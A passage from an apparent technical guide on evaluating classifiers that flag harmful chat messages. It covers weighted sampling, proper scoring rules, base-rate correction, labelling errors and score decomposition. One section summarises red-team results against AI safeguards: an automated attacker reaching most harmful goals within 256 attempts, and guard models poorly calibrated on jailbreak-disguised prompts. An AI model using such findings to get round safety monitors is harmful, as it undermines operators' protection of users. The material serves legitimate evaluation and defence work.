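In a sample with the expected numbers, Calibrated's Brier penalties add up to 0.999 in the ordinary band, 90 in the ambiguous band and 32 in the dangerous one. The weighted average is

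(98 × 0.999 + 1.8 × 90 + 1 × 32) / 100,000 = 0.00292,

the same as on all 100,000 messages.

Without the weights, Calibrated would seem to catch 260 of 261 harmful messages and flag 48% of the benign ones, the same distortion that verification bias causes. Because the weights restore the original mix, they also let the tester oversample by a feature the classifiers don't have access to, such as account age.

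The method fails if any message has no chance of being selected. A tester who labelled no messages from the ordinary band would find none of Calibrated's misses and would report a hit rate of 100%. Weighting could not correct this error.

Within each band, a tester can also favour the cases that look most like errors, using signals such as the model's own uncertainty. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this combination on six datasets. On images of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave about a ninth of the squared error of random sampling. The gains were often much smaller. On breast cancer data, choosing by the signal alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding bands made the method 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.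 On another set of digits, adding bands made the method less efficient.

Selecting test messages by the classifier's uncertainty is risky when dangers are rare. An attack that the classifier confidently passes has a tiny chance of being selected, and if it is selected, its huge weight dominates the result. The tester can limit this by setting a minimum chance of selection. If every message has at least a 1 in 200 chance, no weight exceeds 200.

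### How many labels the ordinary band needs

Oversampling leaves one weak spot. The 1,000 ordinary messages should contain one harmful message, but they may easily contain none or two, and each one counts as 98. If the other two bands come out as expected, the results look like this:

| Harmful messages found among the 1,000 | Chance | Estimated number in the band | Calibrated's estimated hit rate |
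|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 98 | 78% |
| 2 | 18% | 196 | 63% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 294 or more | 54% or less |

With n labels in a band of N messages, of which a share p are harmful, the standard error of the estimated number of harmful messages is

N × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is about 98 for the ordinary band, as large as the estimate itself, and about 11 for the ambiguous band. The dangerous band has none because the tester labels all of it.

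When harm is rare, the relative error is close to 1/√(np), and np is the number of harmful messages the tester expects to find. Cutting the error to 20% therefore takes 25 harmful messages, or about 25,000 labels. If the tester only wants to know about these particular 98,000 messages, and not the future traffic they represent, about 20,000 are enough, because the sample then covers a substantial part of the band:

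25,000 / (1 + 25,000/98,000) ≈ 20,000.

A better feature for choosing which messages to label can save most of this work. Suppose other users have reported the senders of 2,000 messages in ordinary traffic, including 78 of the 98 harmful ones. The tester could label all 2,000 and about 4,750 of the rest, reaching the same 20% error with about 6,750 labels. If no such feature exists, the tester has to collect the full number of labels or admit that the hit rate is uncertain.

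### How labelling errors create false harm

Labelling 25,000 messages instead of 1,000 makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct for errors in the labels. Suppose reviewers mark 0.5% of the 97,902 benign ordinary messages as harmful. This adds about 490 false harms to the 438 real ones. Calibrated's hit rate at 0.05 would then appear to be 37% instead of 78%. Its probability of 0.001 for ordinary messages would look six times too low, and a classifier that raised it to 0.006 would get a better Brier score.

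The opposite mistake has a much smaller effect. If reviewers overlooked 10% of the harmful messages, they would miss only 44. When nearly all messages are benign, even a small error rate on them can produce more false alarms than there are harmful messages.

The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second reviewer check every ordinary message marked harmful. Among 1,000 labelled messages, there would be about six of these, typically one truly harmful and five mislabelled. If the second reviewer repeats one mistake in ten, the 490 false harm labels fall to 49. Messages should be chosen for a second check based on their first label, not on the classifier's output. If reviewers recheck only the messages where a classifier disagrees with the label, they will correct the label errors that lower its score and leave those that raise it.

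Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) found in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that uncertain labels are a common problem in detecting malware and network attacks. They advise checking labels by hand or waiting for the labels to settle, since the verdict on a file can change over time. They also warn against removing cases with uncertain labels from a test set.

### What training on balanced data does to probabilities

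Models trained on data rich in dangerous cases, such as a balanced dataset, overstate risk, which follows from the odds formula.

Besides running simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about a fifth of which were malignant. Balancing the training data made the predicted odds of cancer roughly four times too high and left discrimination unchanged. Lowering the threshold of the ordinary models caught about as many cancers as balancing did. At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary models caught only about 30% of the cancers and the balanced ones about 70%, but the ordinary models also caught about 70% at a threshold of 0.19, the share of cancers in the training data.

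Later studies tested more flexible models. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 situations with six algorithms. In every situation, models trained without balancing were calibrated as well as or better than models trained with it. Shifting the balanced models' probabilities afterwards corrected their average but didn't always fix other calibration errors.

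Balancing sometimes improves discrimination. Carriero and colleagues found this for two algorithms when only 2% of patients had the condition. Andersen and colleagues studied ten datasets. In one, on low blood sugar in intensive care, discarding common cases raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but it also made the predicted probabilities much less accurate, raising the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

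The distortion can be large. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a model whose developers gave each person who died by suicide 124 times the weight of each person who did not. Under those weights, the odds formula gives a best answer of 11% rather than 0.1% for someone whose risk is one in 1,000.

### Correcting for a known base rate

When the only difference between the training data and real use is the share of harmful cases, the developer can reverse the distortion. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give the formula. If π₀ is the share of harmful cases in the training data and π is the share in use, then

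corrected odds = stated odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

A classifier trained on a balanced version of the 100,000 messages would ideally give an ambiguous message a probability of 0.96, or odds of about 25. Dividing those odds by 227 gives 0.11, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.10.

The formula also applies if traffic changes later. If the base rate fell from 0.438% to 0.1%, the probability that an ambiguous message is dangerous would fall from 0.10 to 0.025. An operator who considers a miss nineteen times as bad as a false alarm should then stop flagging ambiguous messages.

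Like the multiplier of 227, the correction assumes that the mix of cases within each group stays the same. Randomly discarding or duplicating cases preserves that mix, but other methods don't. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that the correction repaired models trained after common cases were discarded, but not models trained with synthetic rare cases. The synthetic cases are blends of real ones, so they change what rare cases look like as well as how common they are.

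Discarding cases can also leave too few to train on. One of Liu's datasets had only 34 rare cases, and balancing it left about 50 cases for training. Expected calibration error rose from 0.8% to 39.5%, mostly because the training set was so small.

Liu recommends recalibrating on separate data instead of relying on the formula. Recalibration reduced the average calibration error of the models trained with synthetic cases from 6.1% to 2.1%. The separate data can be a weighted sample of real traffic, as long as the tester doesn't reuse the same messages in the final test. Developers who look only at F1 may not notice the calibration error, because F1 rose with every balancing method Liu tried.

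### Attackers who choose their cases

Weights and base rates describe a stable population, but attackers respond to the classifier. If a filter blocks one way of asking for help with a weapon, they try another. The harmful messages then look different, and the base-rate formula's assumption of a stable population no longer holds. Even a perfectly calibrated probability describes only what senders did before the filter changed.

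Red-team prompts, which testers write to get past the defences, are even further from a random sample. The number that succeed depends on how hard the red team tries. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a test in which Reflection AI researchers ran an automated attacker against the company's own model with 100 harmful goals. The attacker achieved half of the goals within 30 attempts per goal and 84% within 256. An older attack method achieved 54% within 256. The model and its defences were the same in each case, so none of these figures can be treated as the general rate at which attacks succeed.

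Probabilities may also become less reliable under attack. Liu and colleagues tested guard models on prompts disguised by known jailbreak methods. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on these prompts but an expected calibration error of 34.9%, compared with an average of 14.4% on ordinary benchmarks. If nearly all of the disguised prompts were harmful, part of that error arises simply because the guard gave probabilities below 1, but its confidence was clearly much lower than its hit rate justified.

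Testers can't calculate precision, calibration or an all-traffic Brier score from red-team prompts, because the red team chose the share of attacks in the set. A test against attackers should still count false alarms as well as misses, since a filter that flags everything is useless however clever the attackers are. Testers can measure false alarms on ordinary users' messages, because most users aren't attackers and don't reword what they write to get past a filter.

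### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic first

A tester can therefore use representative traffic to set the threshold, for example at the lowest value that keeps the false alarm rate at or below 2%. The tester then measures the hit rate on the red-team prompts at that threshold.

Suppose a red team writes 300 attacks on the chat service. Of these, 60 look plainly dangerous, 150 look ambiguous and 90 look ordinary.

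| | Hit rate on attacks, flagging at 0.05 | False alarm rate on traffic at 0.05 | Hit rate on attacks, false alarms capped at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 70% | 1.7% | 70% |
| Alarmist | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Complacent | 20% | 0.04% | 70% |

With a fixed threshold of 0.05, Alarmist scores best by flagging everything. Once each classifier has a threshold that meets the cap, all three tie, as they should, because they rank messages in the same order. Exaggerating risk no longer improves a classifier's score, but comparing them this way doesn't detect the errors in Alarmist's and Complacent's probabilities, so the tester still has to check calibration on the weighted sample of traffic.

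Reflection AI used this design to test a probe, setting the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult benign sessions. In new sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. Reflection AI also replayed attacks that Gray Swan, a security company, had made on its model, and estimated that the probe would cut their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But replayed attacks can't adapt to the probe, and attackers who could see which attempts it blocked would probably do better.

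The method depends heavily on which benign cases are used to set the threshold. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same subjects. A low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to these harmless requests. With thresholds set on other data, the main probes blocked most of them.

A threshold can also turn out to be too high. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages. For a trial at a company, its developers chose a threshold that had caught 90% of malicious packages in earlier data, with a false alarm rate of 10%. No attack happened during the 37-day trial, so they could not calculate a hit rate, but they reported an accuracy of 97.12%. With no attacks, every error was a false alarm, so the false alarm rate was 2.9%, less than a third of the intended rate. The company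 could have lowered the threshold and stayed within its limit.

Operators therefore need to set the threshold on their own traffic, using messages that are not in the final test. Arp and colleagues warn that choosing the threshold on the test data makes results look better than they will be in use.

The hit rate on red-team prompts is useful for comparing classifiers against the same attacks, but it isn't the share of real attacks that the service would stop. If the red team had disguised all 300 attacks as ordinary messages, all three classifiers would have caught none. The hit rate also goes out of date as attackers learn.

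### Trying a range of base rates

An operator also needs to know whether the filter is worth using, which depends on how common attacks are. Arp and colleagues suggest building several estimates of the real mix of cases and analysing each one separately when nobody can know the true mix. For the chat service, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%, the tester can vary both the share of attacks and the hit rate:

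| Share of messages that are attacks | False alarms per attack caught, hit rate 70% | False alarms per attack caught, hit rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 24 | 83 |
| 0.01% | 238 | 834 |

The second column covers the case where attackers have learned to disguise most of their messages. If a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the filter is worth using at both hit rates when 1% of messages are attacks, but isn't worth using at either rate when 0.1% or less are.

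The tester can also calculate the break-even point, the share of attacks above which the filter does more good than harm. With a hit rate of 70%, this is about one message in 800. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, it is about one in 42,000. In that second case, an operator who doesn't know whether the true share is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 can still tell that the filter does more good than harm, because both shares are above the break-even point.

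This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the tester has to guess how far the hit rate will fall once attackers adapt. But counting only misses doesn't remove that uncertainty either, and it leaves out the problems the extra flags cause.

### What failure-only sets are good for

A set of past failures is useful for checking that repaired faults stay repaired. Suppose engineers find that 40 of the harmful messages that Calibrated missed were written in a simple code, and they add a decoder to read them. Every later version should still catch those 40. If one version misses six of them, the engineers can tell that something has broken without knowing a base rate.

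The check needs a limit on false alarms, because lowering the threshold to 0.001 would also catch all 40. The engineers should keep the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic at its earlier level, and add some harmless messages in the same code to make sure the classifier isn't just flagging anything encoded. If the classifier's answers vary from run to run, they should repeat the test several times.

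Catching the original 40 doesn't prove that the repair works on new messages, since the classifier may have memorized those 40. Testing it on new examples gives better evidence. If the engineers generate 300 new coded requests at random and the classifier catches every one, its miss rate on such requests is probably below 1%, because a classifier with a 1% miss rate would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time. This result doesn't establish the miss rate for other kinds of attack.

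A tester can also use harmful cases alone to disprove a claim that a filter always blocks a certain kind of request, since one counterexample is enough. Once the tester has set the threshold on ordinary traffic, they can also measure the hit rate using only harmful cases, because benign cases don't affect it.

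## Comparing two classifiers and reading the difference

Two classifiers almost never get the same score, so a tester has to judge whether the difference would persist on new messages. The tester also needs to know whether the difference comes from calibration or discrimination, because poor calibration is usually much easier to fix.

### The difference on each message

The tester scores both classifiers on the same messages, subtracts one penalty from the other for each message, and averages the differences. Calibrated and Complacent differ only on ambiguous messages. On a harmful one, Complacent's Brier penalty is higher by 0.9801 − 0.81 = 0.1701. On a benign one, it is lower by 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099. Over all 100,000 messages, the average difference is

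(180 × 0.1701 − 1,620 × 0.0099) / 100,000 = 0.000146.

To check whether chance could explain a difference, Lerch and colleagues use a test that the economists Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. It divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = √n × average difference / standard deviation of the differences.

If neither classifier were better in the long run, t would fall outside ±1.96 in about 5% of large samples. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average difference.

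With labels for all 100,000 messages, the standard error is 0.000023 and t is 6.3. A tester who treated the two average scores as coming from different messages would get a standard error ten times as large, and the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise. Pairing the scores by message helps because both classifiers get the same large penalty on some messages, such as the 98 harmful ordinary ones, and subtracting one score from the other cancels it.

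A weighted sample needs a slightly different formula. For the earlier sample of 1,000 ordinary, 1,000 ambiguous and 200 plainly dangerous messages, the squared standard error is

Σ (band's share of traffic)² × (variance of the differences in the band) / (messages labelled in the band).

Only the ambiguous band contributes here, so the standard error is 0.018 × 0.054 / √1,000 = 0.000031. The interval runs from 0.00009 to 0.00021, so Calibrated is clearly better. With 2,200 messages drawn at random from all traffic, the standard error would be 0.00016, larger than the difference.

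Resampling gives an interval without a formula. From each band's sample, the tester draws as many messages as that sample contains, putting each one back before the next draw, then recalculates the average difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If none of the 1,000 ordinary messages is harmful, no redrawn sample will contain a harmful ordinary message either, so resampling can't make up for harm that is missing from the original sample.

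Both methods assume the messages are independent, but attackers often send many versions of one request. Suppose the 100 harmful ambiguous messages in the sample came from ten people who each sent ten near-copies. The real standard error would be about three times as large, and the interval would include zero. Redrawing whole senders instead of single messages accounts for this. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their weather comparison. Their intervals treat scores at different places and times as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

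### Whether weighted scores detect more

Here the bounded Brier score, for cost ratios from 0.01 to 0.10, stresses rare dangers but needs no fewer labels than the plain Brier score to detect this difference. It raises Complacent's shortfall from 5% to 44% by dividing every difference by 0.18. The standard error grows by the same factor, so t is still 4.7.

Lerch and colleagues found much the same in simulations that drew values from a normal distribution and compared the correct forecast with one that made extremes too likely. As they moved the region the weighted score emphasized further into the tail, they enlarged the sample so that about five values always fell in that region. Tests with weighted scores became more powerful as the region became more extreme because the samples were larger. On the same samples, the ordinary log score did at least as well. In their study of US growth and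 inflation, the weighted score also generally gave weaker evidence for the better model.

Suppose one of two forecasts is exactly right and a tester wants to know which. The Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933) shows that, for any fixed rate of false positives, the most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecast gave to everything that happened divided by the probability the other gave. For independent cases, the logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two forecasts' total log scores. A test based on the ordinary log score is therefore close to the best possible, and weighting the score can only discard information.

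The lemma doesn't settle the matter when both forecasts are wrong, as they usually are. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, replied that weighted scores are meant for forecasts that are good in the region that matters and bad elsewhere. They simulated two forecasts, one wrong only about low values and the other wrong only about high values. Unweighted scores did not distinguish them, because the two were equally wrong overall. Scores that gave more weight to high values correctly favoured the forecast that was right about those values.

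They found a similar pattern in two models of Deutsche Bank's daily share returns. The models did about equally well on the ordinary log score (t = −0.39). A score that gave more weight to losses of more than 1% favoured one model (t = 2.38), while one that gave more weight to gains favoured the other (t = 1.93), though this second result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

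The same thing can happen at the chat service. Suppose a fourth classifier, Hesitant, gives correct probabilities except that it rates the plainly dangerous messages at 0.50 instead of 0.80. This error changes no decision for anyone who considers a miss at least as bad as a false alarm. Yet Hesitant's plain Brier score is 0.00310, slightly worse than Complacent's 0.00306, and the sample of 2,200 was not enough to tell the two apart. On the bounded score, Hesitant ties with Calibrated and beats Complacent with t = 4.7.

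A tester should therefore choose weights that match how serious each kind of error is, and get more statistical power by labelling more of the right cases. How a weighted score treats cases outside the region of interest also matters. *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (De Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023) compares two methods. Conditioning ignores those cases, while censoring keeps them but records only that they fell outside the region. Censoring preserves more information and gives more powerful tests. It also keeps the probability that the forecast assigned to the region as a whole, which for a risk classifier is the probability of harm.

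### Samples that contain no harm

Weighted scores can even favour the wrong forecast when the sample is small. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew 100 values from a distribution in which high extremes were fairly common. They compared a normal distribution, which made such extremes too rare, with a better forecast that mixed the normal distribution and the true one. As they moved the region emphasised by the weights further out, the tests favoured the better forecast less often, and two of the three weighted scores favoured the normal distribution more often.

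This happens because a very extreme region usually contains none of the 100 values. The score then depends only on how much probability each forecast gave to the region, and the forecast that gave less scores better. Similarly, a test sample without harmful cases favours the risk classifier that assigns lower risk. A program that always outputs 0 gets a perfect score on such a sample, just as a program that always outputs 1 does on a failure-only test set.

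Garratt (2016), in *Discussion of "Forecasters’s Dilemma"*, suggested trying other sample sizes. For the chat service, we can calculate how often Complacent would beat Calibrated by luck when the tester labels only a few ambiguous messages:

| Ambiguous messages labelled | Complacent has the better Brier score | Complacent has the better log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 35% |
| 20 | 39% | 12% |
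| 50 | 11% | 3% |
| 100 | 6% | 1% |

Calibrated gets the better Brier score only if more than 5.5% of the labelled messages are harmful, and the better log score only if more than 4.0% are. The true share is 10%, but small samples often contain a lower share. If one message in a sample of 20 is harmful, the share is 5%, so Calibrated gets the better log score but the worse Brier score.

Rarer harms need far larger samples. Suppose every message had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. A random sample of 2,200 messages would contain no catastrophe 80% of the time, and a classifier that gave catastrophe a probability of zero would then score better than one that gave the correct probability. Increasing the weight on catastrophes doesn't help, because it multiplies both classifiers' penalties equally. The tester has to find more catastrophes through a feature known beforehand, or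 include milder harms of the same kind that happen more often. If neither is possible, the test can't rank classifiers on catastrophes.

### Splitting a score into its parts

Once a difference is large enough to trust, the tester can find out what kind of error causes it. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average of any proper score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

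*Uncertainty* is the score of a program that always predicts the base rate, so it is the same for every classifier on the same test set. To calculate the other two parts, the tester must refit the classifier's probabilities to the outcomes. *Discrimination* is how much better the refitted probabilities score than that program, and *miscalibration* is how much worse the original probabilities score than the refitted ones.

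The refitting method is *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The tester groups the messages by stated probability, sorts the groups from lowest to highest, and replaces each stated probability with the share of messages in that group that were harmful. If a group has a lower share than the one before it, the tester merges the two and uses their joint share, repeating this until the shares never fall. In a weighted sample, each message counts according to its weight.

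For Alarmist, the stated values 0.05, 0.85 and 0.99 become 0.001, 0.10 and 0.80. These already rise, so no merging is necessary. Complacent's probabilities become the same three numbers, which are also Calibrated's. The Brier scores therefore split like this, apart from rounding:

| | Brier score | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.00292 | 0.00436 | 0.00144 | 0 |
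| Alarmist | 0.01547 | 0.00436 | 0.00144 | 0.01255 |
| Complacent | 0.00306 | 0.00436 | 0.00144 | 0.00015 |
| Always the base rate | 0.00436 | 0.00436 | 0 | 0 |

Alarmist scores far worse than the constant program, but it discriminates as well as Calibrated. The operator can repair it without retraining by replacing its three outputs with the right ones. This repair wouldn't help the constant program, because it gives every message the same output. The AUC is 0.88 for all three classifiers, so it can't show which of them needs repair.

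Some testers report the AUC together with the expected calibration error. Flores and colleagues object that these two numbers can't be combined meaningfully. The discrimination and calibration parts of a proper score are in the same units, so a tester can see whether better discrimination makes up for worse calibration. In their breast cancer data, XGBoost had a slightly better log score because its much better calibration outweighed its slightly worse discrimination.

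Rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, show how a total score can mislead. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined forecasts for 86 days in the summer of 2016. The European Centre's ensemble had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always giving the average frequency of rain. A reference forecast based on past rainfall scored 0.234. But the ensemble had better discrimination, at 0.044 compared with 0.032, so if both were refitted, it would score 0.200 and the reference forecast 0.212. The European Centre's single high-resolution forecast likewise differed from the AI forecasts compared with it mainly in calibration.

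Judging forecasts by calibration alone is just as risky. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, studied forecasts of the loss that an investment in the US stock market would exceed on only 1% of days. A crude method that used only the previous 250 trading days passed the calibration test, while a model that used price movements within each day failed it. The model that failed had the better overall score (4.02 against 5.11, where lower is better) because its discrimination was more than three times as high. Banking rules rely heavily on such calibration tests, so the worse forecast can pass and the better one fail.

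Refitting to a small sample also fits noise, which makes both discrimination and miscalibration look larger than they are. With 2,200 random messages, even Calibrated would show a miscalibration of about 0.00011, compared with Complacent's real 0.00015. With the weighted sample, it would show about 0.000004. Dimitriadis and Puke refit with a straight line, which is less prone to this problem. They also provide the first tests of whether two forecasters differ in calibration or discrimination. In US inflation surveys, they found that professional forecasters had significantly better discrimination than consumers, though the overall scores usually did not differ significantly.

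A graph of the refitted probabilities against the stated ones shows where a classifier goes wrong. Dimitriadis and colleagues add a band that shows how far the curve could stray by chance if the stated probabilities were right. They draw it by simulating outcomes from those probabilities many times and refitting each time. The older method groups forecasts into bins of equal width, and for one set of Niamey forecasts the graph looked completely different with 9, 10 or 11 bins. A logarithmic scale suits rare dangers, because on a linear scale Complacent's error between 1% and 10% takes up less than a tenth of the axis.

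### Three checks on a reported result

The first check for whether a test rewards over-flagging requires only the labels, not a classifier. The tester scores a program that always flags and one that never does. If either does as well as the leading classifiers, the test can't be used to choose among them. If the test scores probabilities, the two programs always output 1 and 0, and a third that always outputs the base rate is worth adding.

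The second check is to multiply a classifier's stated odds by ten and see whether its score improves. These are Calibrated's Brier scores with several multipliers:

| Odds multiplied by | All messages | Balanced | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.286 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.158 | 0.312 |
| 227 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.149 |
| 10,000 | 0.826 | 0.416 | 0.002 |

On the full traffic, any exaggeration makes the score worse. On the balanced set, the score improves until the multiplier reaches 227, the factor by which balancing inflates the odds. On the harmful messages alone, the score keeps improving as the multiplier grows.

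If exaggerating a classifier's risk estimates improves its score, the test may be faulty, or the classifier may really understate danger. For example, multiplying Complacent's odds by ten very slightly improves its Brier score on the full traffic, because the gain on the ambiguous messages outweighs the loss on the others. To distinguish the two explanations, the tester can first recalibrate the classifier on a separate weighted sample of real traffic. If exaggeration still improves the score by much, the test is faulty.

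For the third check, the tester recalculates any average over several datasets without the datasets that contain only harmful or only benign cases. For the guard models, leaving out the two all-harmful sets changed which guard had the lowest calibration error.

### What a report should state

The table lists what a reader needs to judge a comparison, with the values for Calibrated and Complacent. It assumes that the weighted sample contained the expected number of harmful messages.

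| Figure | Calibrated and Complacent |
|---|---|
| Messages labelled, and how the tester chose them | 1,000 of 98,000 ordinary and 1,000 of 1,800 ambiguous, at random; all 200 plainly dangerous |
| Harmful messages found in each band | 1, 100 and 160 |
| Check on the labels | Second reviewer for every ordinary message marked harmful |
| Estimated base rate | 0.44% |
| Score, and cost ratios chosen in advance | Bounded Brier score, lower is better; a miss 9 to 99 times as bad as a false alarm |
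| Scores | 0.00184 and 0.00265 |
| Difference, with 95% interval | 0.00081 (0.00048 to 0.00114) |
| Scores for flagging nothing and everything | 0.00414 and 0.0548 |
| Discrimination, plain Brier score | 0.00144 for both |
| Miscalibration, plain Brier score | 0 and 0.00015 |
| Hit rates at a threshold of 0.05 | 78% and 37% |
| False alarm rates at 0.05, all benign messages | 1.7% and 0.04% |
| False alarm rates at 0.05, ambiguous benign messages | 100% and 0% |
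| Precision at 0.05 and the estimated base rate | 17% and 80% |

The report should also state whether several messages came from the same sender, and how the interval accounts for that. The base rate and both hit rates depend heavily on the single harmful message found in the ordinary band, so they need their own intervals. The difference in scores is much more certain, because the two classifiers treat messages in that band identically and any error there cancels out.
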